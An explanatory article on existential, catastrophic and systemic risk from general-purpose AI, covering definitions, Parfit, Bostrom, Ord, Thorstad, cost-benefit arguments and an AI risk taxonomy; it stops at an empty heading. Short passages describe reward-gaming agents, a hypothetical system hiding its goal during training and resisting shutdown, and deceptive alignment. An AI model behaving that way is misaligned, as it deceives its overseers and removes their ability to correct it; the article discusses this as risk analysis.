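# Existential risk and recoverable societal harm from general-purpose AI

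## What existential, catastrophic and systemic risk mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss so deep that humanity never regains its prospects. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) discuss that danger alongside many that would be severe but temporary, such as a banking panic or a wave of unemployment. They disagree about whether the two differ only in size or also in kind. Part of the difficulty is that writers on AI use three terms for very large dangers (existential, global catastrophic and systemic risk), each with a different origin. Only existential risk is usually defined by the permanence of the harm.

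The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems and products (European Commission, *Article 3*). Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the most familiar example. Because these models have so many uses, a fault in one spreads to many systems. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias. If firms use it for hiring, lending and content moderation, the bias affects all three at once.

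### Four senses of "risk"

The word "risk" is slippery even before anyone puts an adjective in front of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates its common meanings with examples about smoking. Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face: here the word names an unwanted event that may or may not happen. Smoking is itself a health risk, and there the word names the cause. The risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%, which is a probability. In many technical fields, finally, risk is an expected cost: the probability of the event multiplied by some measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. The encyclopedia traces that usage to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. (It has a fifth sense too, from decision theory, in which people decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities.)

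All four senses of "risk" appear in writing about AI, sometimes in the same paragraph. The word means a cause in "AI is an existential risk" and a probability in "the existential risk from AI is 5%". Hacker and colleagues read the AI Act as combining the probability of a harm with its severity, which is close to the sense of risk as expected harm.

The choice of sense can settle the opening question before anyone has argued it. Take expected cost:

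risk = probability × severity

If severity is measured in deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of some eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, the same as an industrial accident that is certain to kill 8,000. On this measure, extinction and the accident are the same kind of harm and, in this case, the same size. Anyone who thinks this leaves something out, such as the people who would have been born later or the survivors' chance to rebuild, has to include it in the severity term or deny that a single number is enough. The formula is compatible with either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers have criticized the technical definitions for covering too little of what a risk assessment should include.

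### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks into a six-cell grid by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, and intensity is how badly each member would fare. Bostrom gave an example for every cell but one. He left a third dimension, probability, off the grid, but a reader can add it.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
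| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

Existential risks belong in the cell marked X because they are both global and terminal. A global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or irreversibly cripples them in a way that radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Life imprisonment would be terminal for a person, as permanent enslavement would be for a people.

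An endurable risk is one where the victims can recover from the damage or "find ways of coping with the fallout". Bostrom's examples at the global level include threats to the planet's biodiversity, moderate global warming and worldwide recessions, "even major ones". A stifling cultural or religious era might also qualify, even if it covered the entire world, provided it was temporary. So would a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Bostrom called these last two "extremely horrible events" and classed them as endurable only because humanity could eventually recover. At the local scale, they could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

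On this grid, the passing economic crisis and human extinction are in different columns, though a worldwide crisis is in the same row as extinction. Bostrom called the six types "qualitatively distinct", so the grid favors the answer "two kinds". But an endurable harm can be permanent without being existential. Bostrom listed threats to biodiversity among the endurable risks, presumably because people would cope, even though extinct species do not come back.

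The probabilities in this scheme are subjective. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists later established that it could not have. In everyday usage, whether something is a risk tends to depend on the facts, not on what people know. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because the snake has no poison. In Bostrom's sense, then, "AI poses an existential risk" is a claim about what people can rule out today, and it could still have been true when someone made it even if AI later turned out to have been harmless all along.

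In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth, or else to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised this definition to specify that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for desirable future development. It also sorted existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly get.

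- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilization collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismally and irremediably bad.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

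Human extinction is the only class of existential risk that requires everyone to die. In the other classes, people or their successors survive, and whether the outcome counts as existential depends on its being permanent, which the definitions express with words like "never" and "irremediably".

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He describes three forms of catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions cover nearly the same events, but they differ slightly when applied to AI. If intelligent machines replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligent life would arguably not have been annihilated, so the case would have to qualify under the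 second half of Bostrom's definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* explains other definitions, including some that measure the loss of expected value instead of the loss of potential.

The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions but not under the statute. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a regime and still disagree about whether the risk of it is existential, because they use different definitions.

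### Global catastrophic risk

The risk of that tyranny would still count as a global catastrophic risk, which is the chance of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risks are the most extreme kind of global catastrophic risk. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, was a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

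Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, acknowledged that "global catastrophic risk" had no sharp definition and gave examples of what would and wouldn't count. An event that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but one that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage would. They deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need for an exact cut-off. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the book's definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages "or more", which treats an example of a clear case as a threshold.

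The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". "Set back" suggests that civilization might later recover, but the definition does not require it.

The $10 trillion mark is less than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year, so one deep worldwide recession could reach it. Because the term "global catastrophe" describes the size of the harm and not its permanence, it can cover a severe but temporary economic crisis as well as extinction, even though such a crisis counts as endurable on Bostrom's grid.

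### Systemic risk in finance and in the AI Act

The term "systemic risk" was used in finance long before it was used in AI policy. It refers roughly to the way one bank's failure can spread to others. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses. Depositors at healthy banks hear the news and withdraw their money. Those banks then have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets on everyone else's books, and more banks fail. Hacker and colleagues date the term's formal use in the financial literature to the 1980s and 1990s, and its entry into policy to a 1990 report on the links between banks.

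Systemic risk has several definitions in finance. One of the most cited, by Kaufman and Scott, is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz emphasized the chain in which one event sets off successive losses across institutions or markets. A 2010 EU regulation refers to a disruption of the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Under all of these definitions, a failure is systemic if it spreads through the links between institutions and threatens the whole system, however long the damage lasts. The standard example is the 2008 crisis, which the banking system survived.

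The AI Act has borrowed the phrase and changed the meaning. Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text, a systemic risk has three elements:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
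- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from a model into the products that other firms build on it.

The legal definition of systemic risk keeps the financial idea that harm spreads, but mostly replaces linked institutions with the capabilities of a single model. In practice, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Hacker and colleagues object that this focus on a single model runs against decades of research in finance, where the interactions between components make a risk systemic. They also point out that the word "specific" has an odd result. On what they take to be the prevailing reading, a danger counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones, so even a very high danger is excluded if it is equally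 high in both.

A risk can qualify as systemic under Article 3(65) whether or not the harm is permanent, so a disinformation campaign that is forgotten in a year can qualify on the same terms as a catastrophe that never ends. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers, gives examples of systemic risk that include easier development of chemical and biological weapons, problems in controlling autonomous models, and discrimination and disinformation at scale.

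The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that helps the companies behind these models comply with the Act, does address permanence. It takes its essential characteristics of systemic risk from Article 3(65) and adds six "contributing" ones, such as speed and a tendency to cascade. One of the six is that the harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse", but a risk can be systemic without it. The phrase also groups damage that takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair with damage that no one can ever repair, whereas Bostrom and Ord distinguish the two. The code's definition of loss of control refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it doesn't specify for how long, so losing control of one model for an afternoon would qualify.

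### Four views of how they relate

Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension among the code's negotiators over whether "systemic risk" should focus on the more extreme societal or existential dangers, or give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights, that are more likely to occur now. The negotiators compromised. There are four main positions in the wider literature.

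Some writers hold that existential risk differs in kind from harms humanity could recover from and should be treated separately. Others group extinction with discrimination, economic disruption and other large-scale harms. A 2024 review, for example, sorts the systemic risks of general-purpose AI into 13 categories, one of which is "irreversible change". A more recent view is that recoverable harms can accumulate until a society is too weak to recover, so a permanent loss may not require a single decisive event. Some critics argue that the harms AI is already causing should come first, whether or not society at large can recover from them.

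## The view that existential risk is a kind of its own

Three philosophers have done the most to argue that permanent loss is a separate kind of harm. Derek Parfit supplied the central thought experiment in 1984, Bostrom derived a rule for setting priorities from it, and Ord brought the argument to a wide readership in 2020. They held that the harm of a disaster with no recovery goes far beyond the deaths it causes, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterward, though none of them thought recoverable disasters were minor.

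### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is larger. He guessed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

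Parfit compared the wars by how much of human history they would prevent, whereas the majority's answer follows from counting deaths. With today's population of eight billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the rest would add only 80 million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit wrote that if all of this possible history were a day, what has occurred so far would be a fraction of a second. Nearly all of it could still happen if the surviving 1% rebuilt, but extinction would prevent it.

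Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the lost happiness of every later generation. Other people care little about the sum and value what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world community. They would think extinction so bad because the highest achievements are probably still to come. Parfit's favorite example was ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. People can therefore accept his conclusion without being utilitarians, as long as they care about what happens after everyone now alive is dead.

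It also requires the survivors to recover. If the remaining 1% lived on in scattered bands until a drought killed them, the war that killed 99% would be nearly as bad as the one that killed everyone. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thought it reasonable to expect that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent rebuilding.

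### Counting future lives

Suppose that 100 million people are born each year, somewhat fewer than now, for a million years, a thousandth of the time Parfit considered.

100 million births a year × 1 million years = 100 trillion lives

That is 12,500 times the eight billion people alive today. If the loss from extinction includes all of those lives as well as the existing ones, the people killed make up less than 0.01% of it.

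By the same measure, even a slow recovery is a small loss. If a terrible war halved the number of births for the next 1,000 years, 50 billion fewer people would be born. That is more than six times the present population, but only one part in 2,000 of the 100 trillion. A permanent catastrophe is therefore far worse by this measure than a recoverable one, even if the recoverable one is worse than anything in history.

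Bostrom's own estimates are larger. He calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, there would be at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. When he included space settlement and minds that run on computers, his estimate rose to 10^52 lives. He stated the moral assumptions behind these estimates, which are that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person exists yet.

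### Maxipok

In 2002, Bostrom condensed the argument into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. A world that recovers from a ten-year depression is okay, and so is a world that never has the depression, so maxipok on its own gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Under maxipok, lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9% is better than preventing that depression for certain.

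Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom rejected maximin here because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. He argued that since extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does, maximin implies that everyone should party as if it were imminent.

Bostrom applied the rule only to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he did not treat it as absolute, since there are other moral ends. Recoverable disasters still matter under the rule because they can change the chance of an irrecoverable one. Bostrom even said that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. This follows from his premises and shows how far they rank existential risk above other harms, though many readers will take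 it as a reason to doubt the premises.

### When the first error is final

Another argument for a separate category, which doesn't depend on how many people might be born, is that an existential catastrophe would leave nobody in a position to learn from it. Humanity learned to manage most dangers by suffering them, then limiting the damage, working out what went wrong and changing its habits or laws. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, the world wars and AIDS. Ord made the same point to Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). "Humanity mostly learns through trial and error," he said, and this works only when people can still feel the sting of a mistake. He did not think COVID-19 was a plausible existential threat.

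The alternative is to foresee the danger, act while it is still hypothetical and get the precautions right the first time. Bostrom called this "a tall order" and conceded that few institutions could manage it. Attempts might even increase existential risk, because governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties. The concession matters because in 2002 he had argued that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion had failed, other countries should be ready to use force before any attack took place.

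Existential risk is also hard to measure. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but humanity has never gone extinct, so estimates of that risk have to come from theory, and theories contain mistakes. Bostrom pointed out that when an analysis puts a disaster's probability at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw may be far higher, so most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

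Still, people can learn about some existential disasters from smaller events or near misses. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a large one, and governments learned something about nuclear war from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The argument from trial and error is weaker where such events exist and resemble the disaster in question.

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This suggests another reason to fear permanence, since people may be wrong about what is worth wanting. Bostrom argued that a civilization unsure of its values should above all keep the ability to change course. Economists call a related idea quasi-option value.

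### Thorstad's challenge

The figure of 100 trillion lives rests on the assumption that humanity, once past the present danger, survives for a million years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepted expected value and the view that future people count as much as present ones, but asked what happens if the dangers continue.

His starting point is a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. Let S be the value of the future once humanity is certain to survive the present century. S includes this century in full and then, with probability 1 − r, the same prospect again from the start of the next one:

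S = v + (1 − r)S, so S = v/r

Today, humanity has only a 1 − r chance of surviving the present century, so the expected value of the future is

(1 − r) × v/r = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, and survival is worth v/r, so

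gain = fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. When r is high, cutting the risk by a tenth lowers the chance of disaster by more, but surviving the century is worth less because a later century will probably bring the disaster anyway. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains just one century's worth of value.

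At 10 billion births per century, a constant 20% risk per century gives an expected future of 40 billion lives, not 100 trillion. For humanity to have even a 37% chance of lasting a million years, the risk per century would have to be about one in 10,000. Anyone who uses the larger figure is therefore assuming that the future will be very safe, which fits awkwardly with the belief that the present is very dangerous.

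The gain of fv can still be large. By this count, a 10% cut in the risk would be worth a billion lives, which would justify a great deal of effort. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, enough that even a minuscule reduction does more good than almost any other act. An action that lowers the risk by a trillionth of its level gains a trillionth of the value of a century, or a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

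Thorstad then made the model more generous to his opponents. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, reducing risk gains more, but high risk still limits the gain. When value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%. He also considered cutting the risk by 10% in *every* century at once, which, starting from 20%, gains only five-ninths of a century's value. In another paper, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues more broadly that leading models omit morally relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing the risk.

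### If the danger passes

The cancellation happens only because the same r stands for both the risk this century and the risk in every later one. Many people who worry about existential risk think these two risks are very different. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that humanity will be tested "over the next few centuries" and will either act to protect its potential or, in all likelihood, lose it. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called this period the time of perils, when a species has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. In his account, a species that survives this period is fairly safe.

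If the danger lasts for one century and the risk then falls to a low level, s, surviving this century is worth v/s instead of v/r. The gain becomes fr × v/s. With a 20% risk now, a 0.1% risk later and a 10% cut, that is 20 centuries of value, 200 times what the constant-risk model gives. If the danger lasts longer, humanity also has to survive the remaining dangerous centuries, and the gain shrinks quickly. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, when the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period:

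| Risk per century afterward | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If the danger lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

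So the argument depends on whether the risk will fall soon and by a lot. Thorstad considers three reasons to think it will and finds all three inadequate. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad says they gave few details about how this would happen fast enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety, much as they do on clean air. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available. He objects that consumption is the source of the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people worried about extinction blame technology, and that the model assumes societies will spend their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but much less against a hostile AI, which could presumably reach those planets too.

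Thorstad left aside the argument most relevant to general-purpose AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He wrote that the questions this raises were too difficult to address in one paper. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2002. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct, but also recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help reduce other dangers. If both claims are right, AI is a reason to expect high risk now and low risk later, which is the pattern that restores the large numbers. Both claims are speculative, however, and a single ruling authority could be a permanent disaster of another kind.

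Another reply is that even a constant risk may be lower than the pessimists think. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this was at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, the risk over a century is 1% or less, rather than about 9.5%. In Thorstad's model, the expected future then grows from about ten centuries to about a hundred, and lowering the risk by a fixed amount becomes roughly ten times as valuable. But this reply makes lowering the risk more valuable by assuming that the present is less dangerous, which is Thorstad's point.

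Uncertainty about the future probably helps the defenders more. If someone thinks a constant 20% risk is nine times as likely as a time of perils, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, the expected gain from a 10% cut is still about 16 centuries. Nearly all of that gain comes from the time of perils, so the hypothesis can matter even to people who think it unlikely. Thorstad's model does show that the case for astronomical value needs this extra premise about the future, and that a high estimate of today's risk can't establish it.

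### A case that counts only the living

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments don't need to settle most of this dispute. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. Their proposed package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to lower the chance of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

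The calculation then goes as follows:

- Five billion deaths in a world of fewer than nine billion people means that each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that price, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
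- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share of the benefits is about $517 billion, which is more than the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The argument depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment. To defend it, the two authors ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They describe this as a low bar. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the $400 billion cost on their cautious assumptions. The calculation covers the whole package, of which AI research accounts for at most $10 billion,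 so it doesn't establish how much that research would improve safety.

These calculations would give the same answer even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Shulman and Thornley see that as a strength, because they think the argument from future lives implies policies that voters in a democracy would reject. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk. They might cut Social Security, medical care and parks, or train people to live in sealed underground colonies and rebuild civilization after a disaster. A *Book Review* of *The Precipice* illustrates the same problem with Adam in Eden, who shouldn't take up motorcycle racing because all of humanity would die with him. By the same logic, perhaps he and Eve should spend their lives hiding in the safest-looking cave.

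Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for future generations. Exceptions include refuges to help civilization recover after a catastrophe. These do little for most people now alive, so their value depends heavily on the difference between a temporary collapse and a permanent one. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

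### People who do not yet exist

Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Some argue that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who are never conceived lose nothing because they never exist. On this view, extinction is bad for those it kills and for those who see their hopes for the future destroyed, but not for the 100 trillion people who might otherwise have lived. Total war is then worse than Parfit's 99% war mainly because of the 80 million additional deaths.

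Others count future people but give them less weight the later they live. Discounting at 1% a year shrinks the 100 trillion lives to the equivalent of 10 billion, a little more than the present population. Many philosophers find it hard to see why a date of birth should matter, but Thorstad observes that a high constant risk of extinction has much the same effect even if everyone counts equally, because it makes distant people less likely to exist. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites as a dissenter, has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, so long as it isn't too soon.

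Parfit argued against the claim that only harm to particular people counts. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and so change which people are born. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that leads to a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so if their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the choice was worse for none of them. The choice still seems plainly wrong, so Parfit concluded that ethics needs a principle that doesn't depend on harm to particular people.

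Parfit also admitted that neither he nor anyone else then had a satisfactory theory of when it is legitimate to add up happiness across lives. Simply adding it up leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. The sum of 100 trillion lives relies on this kind of addition.

The objection leaves some reasons to treat extinction as special. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that people now alive have reason to continue. Bostrom also suggests that each generation may owe it to its ancestors to pass on what they left. These reasons support a strong duty to prevent extinction, but they don't yield a multiplier of 12,500. The objection also applies less to catastrophes that people survive. Someone who sees no loss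 in happy people never being born can still think it terrible for billions to be born into a permanent tyranny. Shulman and Thornley note that some people concerned with the long-term future prioritize preventing suffering over ensuring that future generations exist.

### Weighing permanent loss from AI

How much this dispute matters for AI depends on the probabilities. Suppose an AI-driven crisis has a 50% chance of killing 10 million people, and society would recover afterward. Its expected toll is five million deaths. The table shows how likely AI-caused extinction would have to be for the two dangers to be equally bad.

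| What counts as lost in an extinction | Size of the loss | Chance at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 billion lives | 1 in 1,600 |
| Births from this century on, at a constant 20% risk per century | 50 billion lives | 1 in 10,000 |
| Births over a million safe years | 100 trillion lives | 1 in 20 million |

Even if we count only people alive today, a small chance of permanent loss can outweigh a much larger chance of recoverable harm. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% should worry about it more than about the imaginary crisis on all three counts. Counting future lives changes the ranking when the chance of extinction is very small, and in the last row extinction outranks the crisis even at odds that no one can estimate. Bostrom's point about flawed analyses adds to the difficulty, because it is hard to see how anyone could show that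 a danger from AI is less likely than one in 20 million. Philosophers worry about theories that let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything, a problem they call fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledged that very small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

The argument from trial and error does not depend on such extreme numbers. Shulman and Thornley describe a system trained in a video game to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the system kept going right, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Another system learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could never lose. They wrote that such failures had mattered little because people could shut the systems down or change what they were rewarded for.

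People who hold this view fear that a much more capable system could learn that letting people switch it off makes its goal harder to achieve. It might then behave well in training and hide that goal until AI systems were strong enough to defeat any human response. When a hiring tool is biased or trading software causes a crash, people can still find the fault and fix it. Proponents of this view consider a lasting loss of control a different kind of harm because people could no longer correct it. They think lessons from earlier failures help only if they still apply to systems that can resist correction.

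## The view that all large-scale harms belong in one list

Regulators and reviewers often put the large-scale harms that AI could cause in a single list, without separating lasting harms from temporary ones or ranking them.

Two European Union laws contain lists like this. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law, gives examples of systemic risk in which models that could copy themselves come directly before models that are biased. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does not define systemic risk at all. As Hacker and colleagues explain, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must instead assess four kinds of it:

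- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence

A platform has to assess all four, however long the harm might last.

### How Uuk and colleagues made their list

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), the review that has "irreversible change" among its 13 categories, takes the same approach to academic writing. The researchers studied how scholars describe systemic risks from AI, which they believed nobody had done systematically before. They used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which they took to mean large-scale risks to society. They knew that the term has another meaning in finance, but chose the Act's definition because they expected the first comprehensive AI law to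 set precedents elsewhere.

To find papers, the reviewers searched for AI terms together with 20 phrases for large dangers, from "societal impact" to "extinction risk". In May 2024, they tested two versions of the search. The first matched words separately, so it would return a record containing both "systemic" and "risk", and the second matched whole phrases. Judging by titles, the reviewers found about 13% of the first search's results relevant and about 25% of the second's, so they used the second. The printed search string contains "existential harm" twice and omits "extinction risk", apparently by mistake. They probably missed few papers as a result, since papers about extinction tend to use the phrase "existential risk" as well.

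Two general academic databases and a legal one returned 1,781 documents, of which 329 were duplicates. Three researchers each screened the titles and abstracts of the other 1,452, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 112. On a closer check they dropped 26 of these, mostly because the documents did not discuss risks, which left 86.

The 86 papers in the review include work on deepfakes, farming, financial regulation, terrorists who might destroy humanity, and the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Fifty-two of them date from 2022 or earlier, before general-purpose models were in wide use. The search criteria also allowed papers about any kind of AI, so the evidence is broader than the review's title suggests.

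### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

From these papers, Uuk and colleagues derived 13 categories of systemic risk.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests, through misaligned goals, loss of control or "rogue AI" |
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale |
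| Economy | Disruption of the labor market, wealth inequality, financial instability, exploitation of workers |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of rights and freedoms |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight, because AI is complex and changes quickly |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |
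| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things |
| Irreversible change | Profound long-term damage to social structures, norms and relationships that may be "difficult or impossible to reverse" |
| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power in those who control AI |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
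| Warfare | AI that amplifies the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

Uuk and colleagues listed the risks alphabetically because, they explained, the risks' relative importance may vary with context and time. They said the risks range from "operational concerns like control and security", through effects on democracy and rights, to "existential considerations" such as irreversible change. Whether irreversible change should be a category is debatable, since damage to democracy or the environment could also be permanent. None of the 13 definitions mentions extinction, although several of the papers are about it.

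The review also lists 50 sources of risk, meaning things that cause or contribute to a harm. Some are technical, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share human goals during development but behaves dangerously once in use. Others are commercial or political, such as races between developers and the outsourcing of data labeling to low-income countries. This list is also alphabetical, so advertising-driven business models come just before AI in totalitarian regimes. Advertising already pays for much of the internet, whereas a worldwide totalitarian regime maintained with AI's help would be close to the inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

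The line between a category and a source isn't always clear. "Governance" is a category, and its definition refers to how quickly AI evolves, but "rapid development outpacing regulation" is a source. This mixes two senses of "risk", the unwanted event and its cause. The legal scholar Samuel Carey seems to have been misled by this in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), which cites the review as giving thirteen potential *causes* of systemic risk, with fifty supporting factors.

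### What the review can support

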